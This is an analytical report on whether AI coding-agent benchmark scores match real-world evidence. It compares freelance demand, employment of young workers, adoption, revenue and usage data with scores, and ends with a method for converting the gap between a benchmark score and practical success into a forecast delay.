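The same agents could therefore reduce programmers' work by more than a third or increase it by half, depending on the elasticity of demand. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, also note that higher productivity can lower or raise employment in an occupation, depending on this elasticity. In the middle column, the number of programmers stays the same whether the agents are useless or very good.

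Very high scores are harder to reconcile with stable employment. If agents did 60% of the work, clients would have to buy 2.5 times as much software to keep every programmer busy. Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. If agents did that share of the work, clients would have to buy 22 times as much. Employers may take years to adapt, but in the long run stable employment would be strong evidence that such a score is not the share of work automated.

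Comparisons within a market are more informative than its total size. Automation should reduce demand for simple work before complex work, and firms that adopt AI should spend less on the people it replaces.

### Job postings after ChatGPT

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, was one of the first studies to compare job postings on an online freelancing platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings for software and web development fell by about 21% relative to postings for manual work, which a chatbot was least likely to affect.

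The 21% fall in software postings is relative to postings for manual work, so the actual number of software postings may have changed by a different amount. If manual postings had grown by 10%, for example, software postings would have fallen by only 13%. The comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both kinds of work equally, such as a general slump on the platform, but not of causes specific to software, such as technology companies cutting back when interest rates rose.

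The fall of a fifth in demand for freelance developers also came too early for coding agents to have caused it, because they were still too weak. The study covers roughly the first eight months after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a best score of 4.4% on software engineering benchmarks for 2023, rising to 71.7% in 2024.

ChatGPT could still have caused much of the fall in other ways. A client who needed a short script could ask the chatbot for one, run it, and paste back any error messages. SWE-bench may have understated how much demand AI could replace here, because its issues are much harder than the cheapest freelance jobs and the model has to resolve them without the help a client could give.

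Other early studies found that the effect varied by skill. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a review of this research, cites a finding that demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. Some programmers therefore lost out while others benefited.

### Ramp's study of company spending

Stevens works at Ramp, an expense-management software company, and used its records of customers' card payments and invoices. The study covers firms that bought from freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal in each of the first two quarters of 2022. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the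 second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. These figures cover freelancers in all fields, and the records do not show which purchases were for software.

The totals do not show that AI replaced freelancers. AI's share rose by 2.85 percentage points while the marketplaces' share fell by only 0.52 points, so most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere. Stevens looks for substitution within firms using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Here the groups are firms that relied more heavily on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT and firms that relied on them less. The theory is that heavy users had more to gain from trying AI.

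In an invented example, the marketplaces' share of spending falls 18 points among heavy users, from 80% to 62%, and 3 points among light users, from 4% to 1%. In this design, the 15-point difference counts as the effect of the heavy users' greater exposure to AI. AI's share rises from zero to 3.8% among heavy users and from zero to 3% among light users, a difference of 0.8 points. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents of extra AI spending for each dollar of freelance spending lost.

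The differences in this example match those Stevens reports for the most exposed firms, but the paper puts the ratio at $0.03. The paper calls this a 20- to 25-fold cost saving, but $1 divided by $0.03 is 33. A 20- to 25-fold saving would require a ratio of $0.04 to $0.05, which is closer to what the two reported differences imply. For the next most exposed group, the ratio was $0.30, about a threefold saving, and it was statistically significant only in the last quarter. Stevens thinks the true ratio lies between the two groups' figures, which differ tenfold.

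A more serious problem is that much of the fall might have happened without AI. The most exposed firms are those that spent at least 75% of their money on freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022, when the sample average was below 1%. Such a firm is probably very small or in the middle of an unusual project. As it grows, rents an office or finishes the project, the freelance share of its spending will drop whether or not it uses AI. This is regression to the mean, which is likely when firms are chosen by their spending in one period.

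The design assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges that this may not hold, because the most exposed firms' spending on marketplaces had already fallen significantly between late 2021 and early 2022. The later drop was larger and lasted longer, but the earlier one means that AI may not account for all 15 points. If 10 of the 15 points would have happened anyway, the ratio would be 0.8 to 5, or $0.16, and the saving would be about sixfold.

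Even if the ratio is correct, it shows a saving only if the AI did the same work as the freelancers. Firms may instead have dropped some projects, hired employees, or paid freelancers outside the marketplaces. The study also leaves out AI bought from Google and Microsoft, and the cost of engineers to set up and maintain AI systems. Just after the period the study covers, agents still failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index, so firms were probably not using agents to replace freelancers on many whole projects.

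Ramp has a commercial interest in attention-grabbing findings about how companies can save money, and outsiders can't check its private data. Its customers may also adopt new software faster than other firms. Upwork's results are another reason to doubt that the sample represents the market. By the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces' share of spending in Ramp's sample had fallen by almost four-fifths, but Upwork (2025) reported that total client spending on its platform that quarter had grown by 2% over the year.

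### Skill and price on Upwork

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied which freelancers clients hire. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers in all fields from January 2021 to March 2026. All of them had started at least one contract in 2022, and together they completed 2.26 million contracts.

For each quarter, the researchers built a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer gets from their hourly rate and three kinds of evidence of skill: their self-description, their education and experience, and their reputation with past clients. To measure the importance of each of these four inputs, they ran the model with every combination of them and calculated how much each one changed the prediction on average. They then compared fields by how much of their work a language model could speed up.

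After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts in translation, the most exposed field, fell by 7.0% relative to a field with no exposure. The combined importance of the skill signals fell by 7.8%, while the importance of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of data, the declines reached 9.6% for contracts and 10.1% for the importance of skill signals, and the increase in the importance of price reached 1.8%.

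The four measures add up to predicted demand by construction, so their total must fall when demand falls. The fall in the importance of skill is therefore less informative than the rise in the importance of price, which runs against that decline. Siddiq and Zhang suggest an explanation they call commoditization, in which AI narrows the gap in quality between strong and weak freelancers, so clients have less reason to pay for a strong record.

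If they are right, cheaper freelancers should have taken work from more expensive ones, especially in exposed fields. The data suggest this happened, but not conclusively. The shift was 3.2% over the whole period after ChatGPT, which could have been due to chance. It reached 7.9% in the final year, which is statistically significant by the usual test. But when the researchers shuffled the exposure scores among 102 job categories, about 12% of the shuffles gave a result at least as large.

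The study is also weak evidence about programmers. Its exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time by at least half without loss of quality. Translators score 0.8 and writers 0.615, but web developers score 0.308 and software developers 0.053. These scores cover a language model without a scaffold, so they leave out most of what coding agents can do.

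Combining the exposure scores with the study's main estimate gives a predicted fall in contracts of about 2.8% for web developers and 0.5% for software developers. These figures are not measurements of developers' contracts, and they are far below the 21% relative fall in postings in 2023. If agents have taken a lot of work from developers, the study has put affected workers in its low-exposure comparison group, which would make its estimate of AI's effect too small.

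### Upwork's results in 2026

Upwork's accounts show a decline that steepened during 2026. Gross services volume is the company's measure of client spending on its platform. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals that Upwork (2026) published in August minus the second-quarter figures. The third-quarter amounts come from Upwork's (2026) remarks on its results in November. All these figures cover every field of work.

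| Quarter of 2026 | Gross services volume | Change on a year earlier | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $986 million | −0.2% | $195 million | +1.4% |
| Second | $966 million | −3.6% | $192 million | −1.7% |
| Third | $914 million | – | $186 million | −8% |

Upwork expects a further fall in revenue, to about $173 million in the fourth quarter, which would be 12.8% less than a year earlier, according to FinancialContent's *Upwork’s (NASDAQ:UPWK) Q3 2026 sales beat estimates, stock jumps 14.7%* (2026).

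Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, blames part of the weakness on simple work moving to automation. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that the company had identified about 10% of its volume as more exposed to AI, and that this part was shrinking faster than expected. If that work accounted for the whole decline in the second quarter, its value would have fallen by about 36% in a year, and could have fallen further if other work grew.

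The mix of work has changed as this explanation predicts. In the year to June, the number of active clients fell 4% to 763,000, but spending per client rose 5%. In the year to September, spending per client rose 8%. Contracts worth $100,000 or more were up 7% in the third quarter. Volume from what Upwork calls AI-skilled talent rose 55% to $112 million, or 12% of the total. Some of these people are presumably programmers who connect AI models to clients' systems, so AI may be creating software work on the platform while it removes simpler jobs.

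Upwork had other reasons to lose small clients. It deliberately pursued larger ones, describing its approach to small and medium-sized businesses as "quality over quantity". It also reports that it has changed how it attracts customers because AI assistants are disrupting traditional web search. A client who never finds Upwork in a search might hire a freelancer elsewhere, which would reduce Upwork's volume even though no work had been automated. Investors are also likely to prefer the story that a company is losing its cheapest jobs to AI and gaining expensive ones, and the results don't include figures for software that could test it.

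### Employment of young workers

Freelance platforms are a small part of the labour market, and most programmers are employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compare employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed group and 6% in the whole sample. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, rather than because more left or lost their jobs.

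The 19% figure covers all occupations, including customer service and many kinds of office work. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain it, but this also means it isn't specifically evidence about coding agents.

AI may not be the main cause either. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points behind that in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree cuts this gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8.0, with a standard error of 5.7, which is compatible with no effect. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could indicate which jobs AI does best, in which case adjusting for it removes part of the real effect. The groups had also diverged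 at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add in a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where people mostly use it to assist with their own work. This is evidence that AI contributed to the decline, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. The pattern also fits the explanation that inexperienced workers are more exposed because AI can supply knowledge from textbooks and manuals but not what people learn on the job.

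Vacancies for programmers can reveal a fall in demand early, because employers can stop advertising long before their total staff shrinks. But generative AI makes advertisements easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton, which found that AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. A steady number of software vacancies could therefore hide a fall in hiring. Payroll records don't have this problem, because they count people who were hired.

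### Timing compared with coding scores

The evidence does not show that most of the change in the labour market came after 2024, when coding scores were high. Most of it should have come then if the scores measured how much work AI could take over.

| Date | Leading coding scores | Labour-market result | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | under 5% | Freelance postings 21% lower relative to manual work | Software and web development |
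| July 2025 | over 70% | Young workers' employment 15% below the less exposed occupations' pace | All occupations |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | Young workers' employment 19% below the less exposed occupations' pace | All occupations |

The gap for young workers took 32 months to reach 15%, growing by about half a point a month. It grew slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, by another four points, although agents improved greatly in that time. Researchers cited by SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, date the weaker hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain to 2022, before capable coding agents existed.

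Slow adoption could explain part of the mismatch. A firm that plans its hiring once a year will react late to an agent that became useful in January, and Upwork's steeper decline in 2026 could be an early sign of this delayed reaction. Chatbots could also have caused the early fall in postings, and agents the later changes.

Comparing firms that adopt coding agents with similar firms that don't would separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates more clearly. But firms choose when to adopt, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such studies struggle to separate the effect of AI from the reasons for adopting it. For example, a growing firm may both buy agents and hire programmers. And if agents raise the number of pull requests but not software output, as Chen and Stratton found, a firm has little reason to change how many programmers it employs.

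## Adoption, usage and revenue of coding agents

Firms may not have cut many programming jobs because of AI, but they now pay billions of dollars a year for coding agents. Economists treat purchases as evidence of value because someone who keeps paying for a tool after seeing what it does presumably finds it worth the price. This evidence has advantages over a benchmark, since buyers use the agent on their own private code, judge the results by their own standards and suffer the consequences when it fails. But a purchase shows only that the buyer thinks the tool is worth at least its price, which can be very low for coding agents.

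### How little time a subscription has to save

Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. For an engineer who costs $100 an hour, the plan pays for itself if it saves two hours a month. Two hours is 1.25% of a 160-hour month, equivalent to a speed factor of 160/158, or about 1.013. None of the trials described earlier was precise enough to distinguish a gain that small from zero.

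| Monthly spending per engineer | Hours saved to break even | Share of a 160-hour month | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| $200 | 2 | 1.3% | 1.013 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 12.5% | 1.14 |
| $8,000 | 80 | 50% | 2 |

The lower rows matter because many companies pay for what they use instead of a flat fee. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A firm that kept paying $8,000 a month per engineer would have to believe that AI doubled the engineer's speed. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that business users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Average spending per programmer would be a much better guide to the value of coding agents than total revenue.

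Buyers can also misjudge whether a tool saves them time. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down. At $100 an hour, a 20% saving is worth $3,200 a month, so they would have paid $200 for a tool that slowed them down. Monthly renewal corrects such mistakes only if buyers notice them, and these developers did not.

The person who uses a coding tool is often not the one who buys it. The measurement company DX found that 92.7% of developers used AI coding tools at least monthly in the winter of 2025–26. Reock's *AI-assisted engineering*, DX's report on these data, notes that adoption was higher in traditional companies than in technology firms and credits the traditional companies' structured rollouts and training. Adoption therefore partly reflects management effort. Sacra reports that Deloitte has made Claude available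 to more than 470,000 employees, a figure that counts everyone with access, whether or not they find it useful.

### Labelled commits, pull requests and projects

The most quoted usage figure is Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) reports a share of 0.7% in the week of September 29, 2025 (180,000 of 27.7 million) and 4.5% in the week of March 16, 2026 (2.6 million of 57.8 million). These counts cover only commits that carry Claude Code's label.

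Total weekly commits more than doubled over the same six months, rising by 30.1 million. Labelled Claude Code commits rose by 2.4 million a week, only 8% of that increase. Unlabelled AI work, other automated accounts and people must account for nearly all the rest, but these counts don't show how much each contributed.

By late November 2026, Claude Code was making 3.8 million labelled commits a week, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). That would be 6.6% of all public commits if the weekly total was still 57.8 million, or 3.3% if the total had doubled again. Claude Code's share of new public pull requests is more certain, at 17.5% on November 30.

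The share of pull requests with any agent's label does not seem to have grown since the summer. It was 21% of 600 in a sample Amplifying published in late August, 21% of 1,805 in its early November edition, and 17.8% of 1,990 at the end of November. A separate count for October across 32 programming languages gives 30.1%, so the choice of sample can affect the figure more than several months of change.

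Labels can also stop identifying an agent's work. The December edition lists only 170 pull requests by GitHub Copilot's agent in the latest week, 99% fewer than four weeks earlier, and nine by Google's agent Jules. Amplifying treats Copilot's decline as real, but it seems more likely that GitHub changed how the agent's work is marked.

Another measure is the share of projects that show any trace of an agent. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for agents' labels in commits and for files that configure or instruct agents, such as AGENTS.md. They estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted agents by February 21, 2026, and 32% to 38% by the end of May. A project counts as an adopter whether an agent wrote one commit or all of them, and an instruction file can remain after everyone has stopped using the agent. This measure can therefore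 rise quickly while people still write most code by hand.

*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that, in widely used software packages, the share of commits with declared AI assistance rose from 0.08% in August 2025 to 4.92% in July 2026. Some of that rise may come from people disclosing AI use they previously kept quiet. Commits authored by an agent under its own name began the year at 0.40%, peaked at 1.33% and ended at 0.41%. Nearly all of these came from Copilot's agent, so the fall may be specific to one product. Still, the growth in these packages came from people who used AI and committed the results under their own names. A high benchmark score for an agent working alone is not direct evidence about that kind of use.

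AI World reports that human-authored code in critical open-source projects fell for two months in a row starting in March 2026. If that trend continued, agents would open more pull requests than people within a year, though AI World says this seems unrealistic.

### Users and hours

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), published in June, reports more than 5 million weekly users for Codex, the company's coding agent, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026) puts the figure at over 40 million by October. That total combines Codex with ChatGPT for Work, an agent for office tasks, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate how fast programmers adopted Codex.

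Anthropic reported in June that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is half of a normal working week, and hard to explain by fashion alone. But the average is subject to a selection effect, because it leaves out anyone who tried Claude Code and gave up. Hours of use also measure an input, so time lost to an unhelpful tool would count in its favour.

### Revenue and what it includes

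AI companies usually report revenue as a run-rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code's run-rate was over $2.5 billion, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). According to a Reuters Breakingviews column, also quoted by Willison, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and a month of subscription sales by 12, then adds the two.

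Later figures for Claude Code are outside estimates. 字母榜's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites the data firm TickerTrends, which estimated about $15.1 billion on August 10.

| Company or product | Run-rate | Date | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | about $15.1 billion | August 2026 | TickerTrends estimate |
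| Anthropic, all products | about $80 billion | End of October 2026 | Sacra estimate |
| OpenAI, all products | over $40 billion | End of July 2026 | 虎嗅网 (2026) |
| Cursor | roughly $4 billion | December 2026 edition | Amplifying |

These rows should not be added together, because Cursor pays Anthropic for models and some revenue would be counted twice. Claude Code's revenue also understates what programmers spend on Claude, since many use it through other companies' products. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, which may make its sales harder to separate in future. OpenAI's total includes ChatGPT subscriptions. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said that its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026), but that business is also much broader than Codex.

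Anthropic's actual revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra, citing the amended prospectus, reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. This increase is the best evidence in the accounts that buyers found the product useful, because they had time to judge it and chose to buy more. However, the figure covers all uses of Claude, not just coding, and a few large customers may account for much of the increase.

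A coding agent can earn very large revenue even if its average uplift is small. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour costs $200,000, so $15.1 billion would pay for about 75,500 engineers for a year. If five million programmers used Claude Code, it would have to save them an average of only 1.5% of their time to cover its cost.

Revenue is also a poor guide to progress. An agent that needs several long attempts uses more text than one that succeeds on the first try, so under usage-based pricing the worse agent can bring in more revenue per task. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If customers ran the same number of tasks, Anthropic's revenue from those tasks would fall by about 40%, and customers would have to run about 67% more tasks to restore it. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates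 that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions

Tasks that cost the same add the same amount to revenue, whatever their type or outcome. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the tasks in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. AI classifiers labeled each session transcript with the kind of work involved, who made the decisions and whether the user succeeded.

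Anthropic valued the work by estimating what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and calibrated the estimates against a public dataset of job postings. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the period. Anthropic also reports a rise of about 25% for the typical task. It considers the estimates too coarse to treat as dollar amounts and uses them mainly for comparisons over time.

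| Kind of session | Change in estimated value | Share of sessions, October | Share of sessions, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building something new | +43% | – | – |
| Operating software | +34% | 14% | 21% |
| Fixing broken code | +32% | 33% | 19% |
| Writing and data analysis | – | about 10% | about 20% |

The overall rise is smaller than the rise in any of the three kinds of work for which Anthropic gives a figure. Either the other kinds gained less, or users shifted towards cheaper kinds of task. Such a shift would distort the overall figure in the same way that a changing mix distorts merge rates on GitHub.

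People were evidently giving Claude Code larger jobs, as would be expected if they had learned to trust it. But task value grew modestly compared with benchmark ability. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by about 81% in the six months from October to April, roughly three times the percentage rise in task value. The two need not match, since programmers' work doesn't get bigger just because an agent could handle bigger tasks.

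A task's estimated price also doesn't measure the value of what the user got. A session that aims at a $500 feature and produces nothing usable could still have a high estimated price. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, and at least partial success 89% of the time. A session counts as a verified success only if a classifier judges that the user succeeded and finds at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or a matching commit. This standard partly overlaps with the ones benchmarks use, so it can't fully check benchmark scores. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe whether people later used the code or threw it away.

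The outcome of a session also depends on the user. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The verified success rate was 15% in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% where the user seemed at least intermediate. The comparison adjusts for the kind and value of the work, but more experienced users may still have asked for things that Claude does well.

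### More adoption than delivery

Company data show much smaller gains in finished code changes than adoption figures might suggest. In a study of its customers, DX found that merged pull requests rose by 10% to 15% between November 2024 and February 2026, while coding agents went from a novelty to a standard tool.

The figure fits DX's survey, in which developers estimated that AI saved them 3.9 hours a week. If they spent those hours on similar work, a 40-hour week would produce 40/36.1 times as much, or about 11% more. The match may be a coincidence, because the survey answers are questionable. Daily users reported saving 4.7 hours a week, but people with no recorded use of AI also reported saving 3.3. Reock attributes this to "shadow AI", meaning the use of personal accounts that employers can't see. Some respondents may also have been repeating common claims about AI.

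Daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, compared with 1.5 for non-users. This difference doesn't measure uplift, because energetic programmers may be more likely to adopt AI. Such comparisons also need caution because, over one quarter, the median rose 9% for daily users (from 2.2 to 2.4) and 25% for non-users (from 1.2 to 1.5). DX had also enlarged its dataset by more than 40%, so the later groups contain different people.

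Pull requests are an imperfect measure of delivery, since agents can change their size as well as their number. Quality improved at some companies, but at others the change failure rate (the share of changes that cause a problem needing an immediate fix) rose by almost two percentage points. The industry benchmark is 4%, so those companies may be shipping up to 50% more defects. DX sells tools for measuring such problems, which gives it a reason to emphasize them, though it has less reason than a seller of agents to report a small gain.

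The academic study *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found an even wider gap with earlier tools. It used a trained classifier to identify AI-written Python functions in 80 million GitHub commits by 200,000 developers. By December 2024, AI was writing an estimated 30.1% of US contributors' Python functions. Yet in comparisons of the same developers over time, moving to 30% AI use was associated with only a 2.4% rise in quarterly commits. Much of the AI code presumably replaced code that the same developers would have written themselves.

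GitHub's totals look far more dramatic. AI World relays data presented by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showing record numbers of merged pull requests, commits and new repositories. But a new repository marks only the start of a project, and someone can now start ten in an afternoon. Counts of new apps and releases would be closer to finished software, though they would still include apps that only their author uses. Chen and Stratton found that activity can rise without a significant rise in software output.

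### Whether usage follows benchmark rank

If benchmark scores measure what buyers care about, customers should switch to a new model when it takes the top score. Several episodes in 2026 fit this prediction, but something else also changed in each.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. According to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a general intelligence index and led it by more than 10% on core programming benchmarks. Codex grew from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year to over 5 million by June. But OpenAI also launched a desktop app, added features for office work and offered free allowances. Claude Code's revenue run-rate also grew, from $2.5 billion in February to an estimated $14 billion in June, despite Opus 4.6's lower programming scores.

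The clearest jump followed the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold within a week and that weekly users passed 8 million. On the day of the release, OpenAI also merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, whose users count towards the 8 million. It also reset everyone's usage limits. Anthropic responded within hours by extending a promotional price and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. Because the better model, wider distribution and cheaper access arrived together, user counts can't separate their effects.

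Claude Code's growth then slowed to 5.2% over four weeks, by TickerTrends' estimate, compared with 20.8% for Codex. Anthropic's total revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than their rivals, and mentions that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Public benchmark scores would not have helped much in predicting the slowdown, since Claude Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro in June. Mowshowitz also lists data-retention rules and a possible summer lull as causes, and some slowdown was likely anyway once the most eager programmers had signed up.

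The choices of customers who can switch between several models are better evidence, because habit and distribution affect them less. Sacra reports that many companies move work between OpenAI and Anthropic as new releases change which model is best for a task. Customers also switch for other reasons. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Price also matters. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by volume of text in mid-August, after OpenAI cut prices steeply, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

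A better test of the link between scores and market share would follow such customers through many releases and compare changes in models' scores with changes in how customers divide their work among them, holding prices and usage limits constant. It would also have to measure market share by completed tasks or spending instead of text, because counting text would inflate the share of models that produce more of it for the same task.

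## What the disagreements imply for forecasting automation

When an agent scores 80% on a benchmark but succeeds 40% of the time in practice, how a forecaster should correct for the gap depends on its cause. The benchmark may be faulty, the job may demand more than the benchmark task, or the outcome data may be misleading, so simply halving the forecast is often wrong.

### The outcomes compared

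In the table below, "too high" and "too low" mean that a bias makes AI look more or less useful than it is. The delay is roughly how long a new model takes to appear in published results. The last column shows whether each kind of evidence is best for checking the ranking of models, the level of their ability, or the trend in their ability.

| Evidence | What it measures | Distance from the benchmark task | Main bias | Delay | Best used for |
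|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' review of benchmark patches | Whether maintainers would merge an agent's code | None: same tasks, human judges | One attempt without feedback: too low | About six months | Level |
| Merge rates on GitHub | Share of agents' pull requests that maintainers merge | Small: real changes that users chose | Users pick the tasks and discard weak attempts: often too high | Weeks | Trend, if the mix of tasks is constant |
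| Randomised trials | Time per task with and without AI | Medium: a person works with the AI | Developers withhold tasks that suit AI: too low | Six months or more | Level of uplift |
| Surveys of users | Speed and value that people report | Medium | People misjudge their own speed: usually too high | Weeks to months | Trend, if the bias is constant |
| Code output at AI companies | Merged code, or the hours it would take by hand | Medium | Work nobody would have done by hand: too high | Months | Trend, if a line of code keeps its value |
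| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects a client would accept | Large: mostly other fields | No contact with clients: too low. Better test conditions: growth too high | Days to months | Ranking |
| Freelance demand and hiring | What clients and employers pay people to do | Large | Interest rates and cheaper software: either direction | A year or more | Trend, in the long run |
| Adoption and revenue | What firms pay for agents | Large | Low prices and bundled access: too high | Weeks to months | Ranking, if customers can switch easily |

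Forecasters mostly need the trend, where the evidence is weakest. Every entry for trend comes with a condition that researchers have rarely been able to meet. Maintainers' review is the cleanest check on level because it uses the benchmark's own tasks, but it takes experts' time, and METR's results appeared about six months after the newest model they covered. Usage data arrive much sooner but reflect a model's price and marketing as well as its quality.

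### Faulty scores, harder jobs and misleading outcomes

A faulty benchmark needs repair or replacement. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, and no fixed discount can correct for that, because leaked answers may help newer models more. But replacing the benchmark breaks the trend. Forecasters can try to join the old series to the new one using models that took both tests, but the size of the break varies by model, as it did between the two versions of FrontierCode.

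If the benchmark is sound but the job demands more than it tests, the forecaster needs to either discount the score or assume that performance on the job will reach today's score later. A discount suits questions about the present. If maintainers accept half of the patches that pass the tests, an agent that scores 80% produces acceptable work about 40% of the time. For forecasts, assuming a delay is usually more sensible, because a permanent discount of one half would cap agents' success rate at 50% even with a perfect score.

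Disagreement with a biased outcome measure is no reason to correct a benchmark score. METR's follow-up trial lost some of the developers who gained most from AI, so its small measured speedup is weak evidence of what the agents could do. Forecasters can recognise such cases by asking what the data would look like if the agents were as good as their scores. Employment could hold steady whether agents were excellent or useless, because clients may buy more software as it gets cheaper. Maintainers' review is more informative, because maintainers would have accepted far more patches if passing the tests meant the work was good.

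### Converting a gap into a delay

Percentages are awkward for measuring progress because they can't go above 100%. An agent that improves steadily will gain many points in the middle of the scale and few near the top. Log-odds stretch out the ends of the scale:

log-odds(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A score of 80% has log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and 40% has log-odds of −0.41, a gap of 1.79. Dividing that gap by the monthly rise in log-odds gives the number of months until performance in practice reaches today's score.

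| Assumed pace of improvement in practice | Total rise in log-odds | Rise per month | Months from 40% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months | 2.60 | 0.32 | 5.5 |
| A third of SWE-bench Pro's pace | – | 0.11 | 16.5 |
| Remote Labor Index: 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year | 3.31 | 0.27 | 6.6 |

On these figures, even a gap between an 80% benchmark score and a 40% success rate in practice amounts to only six to 17 months of progress. The calculation assumes that the score and the success rate describe the same model, that the recent pace continues, and that success in practice improves at the assumed pace. It also treats both percentages as the true chance of success on a typical task.

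Broken tasks undermine that last assumption, and they can make the estimated delay either too short or too long. If 10 points of the final SWE-bench Pro score came from leaked answers or lenient tests, the real rise was from 23.3% to 70.3%, and the delay grows from 5.5 to 7 months. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible to pass, the highest achievable score was 90%. Rescaling both scores to that limit makes progress look faster and shortens the delay to 4.5 months.

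Changes in scaffolds and budgets have a similar effect. The Remote Labor Index's testers gave agents far more time and money in 2026 than in 2025. If the better conditions alone would have raised the first score from 2.5% to 5%, the models themselves improved by about 0.21 a month, and the delay is 8.5 months instead of 6.6.

The largest uncertainty is whether practical performance improves as fast as benchmark scores. In METR's maintainer review, the log-odds of a merge (adjusted for maintainers' strictness with human patches) rose about 70% as fast as the log-odds of passing the tests. If practical performance improved at 70% of SWE-bench Pro's pace, the delay would be about eight months. But METR's estimates are too noisy to rule out that practical performance improves as fast as benchmark scores, or much more slowly.

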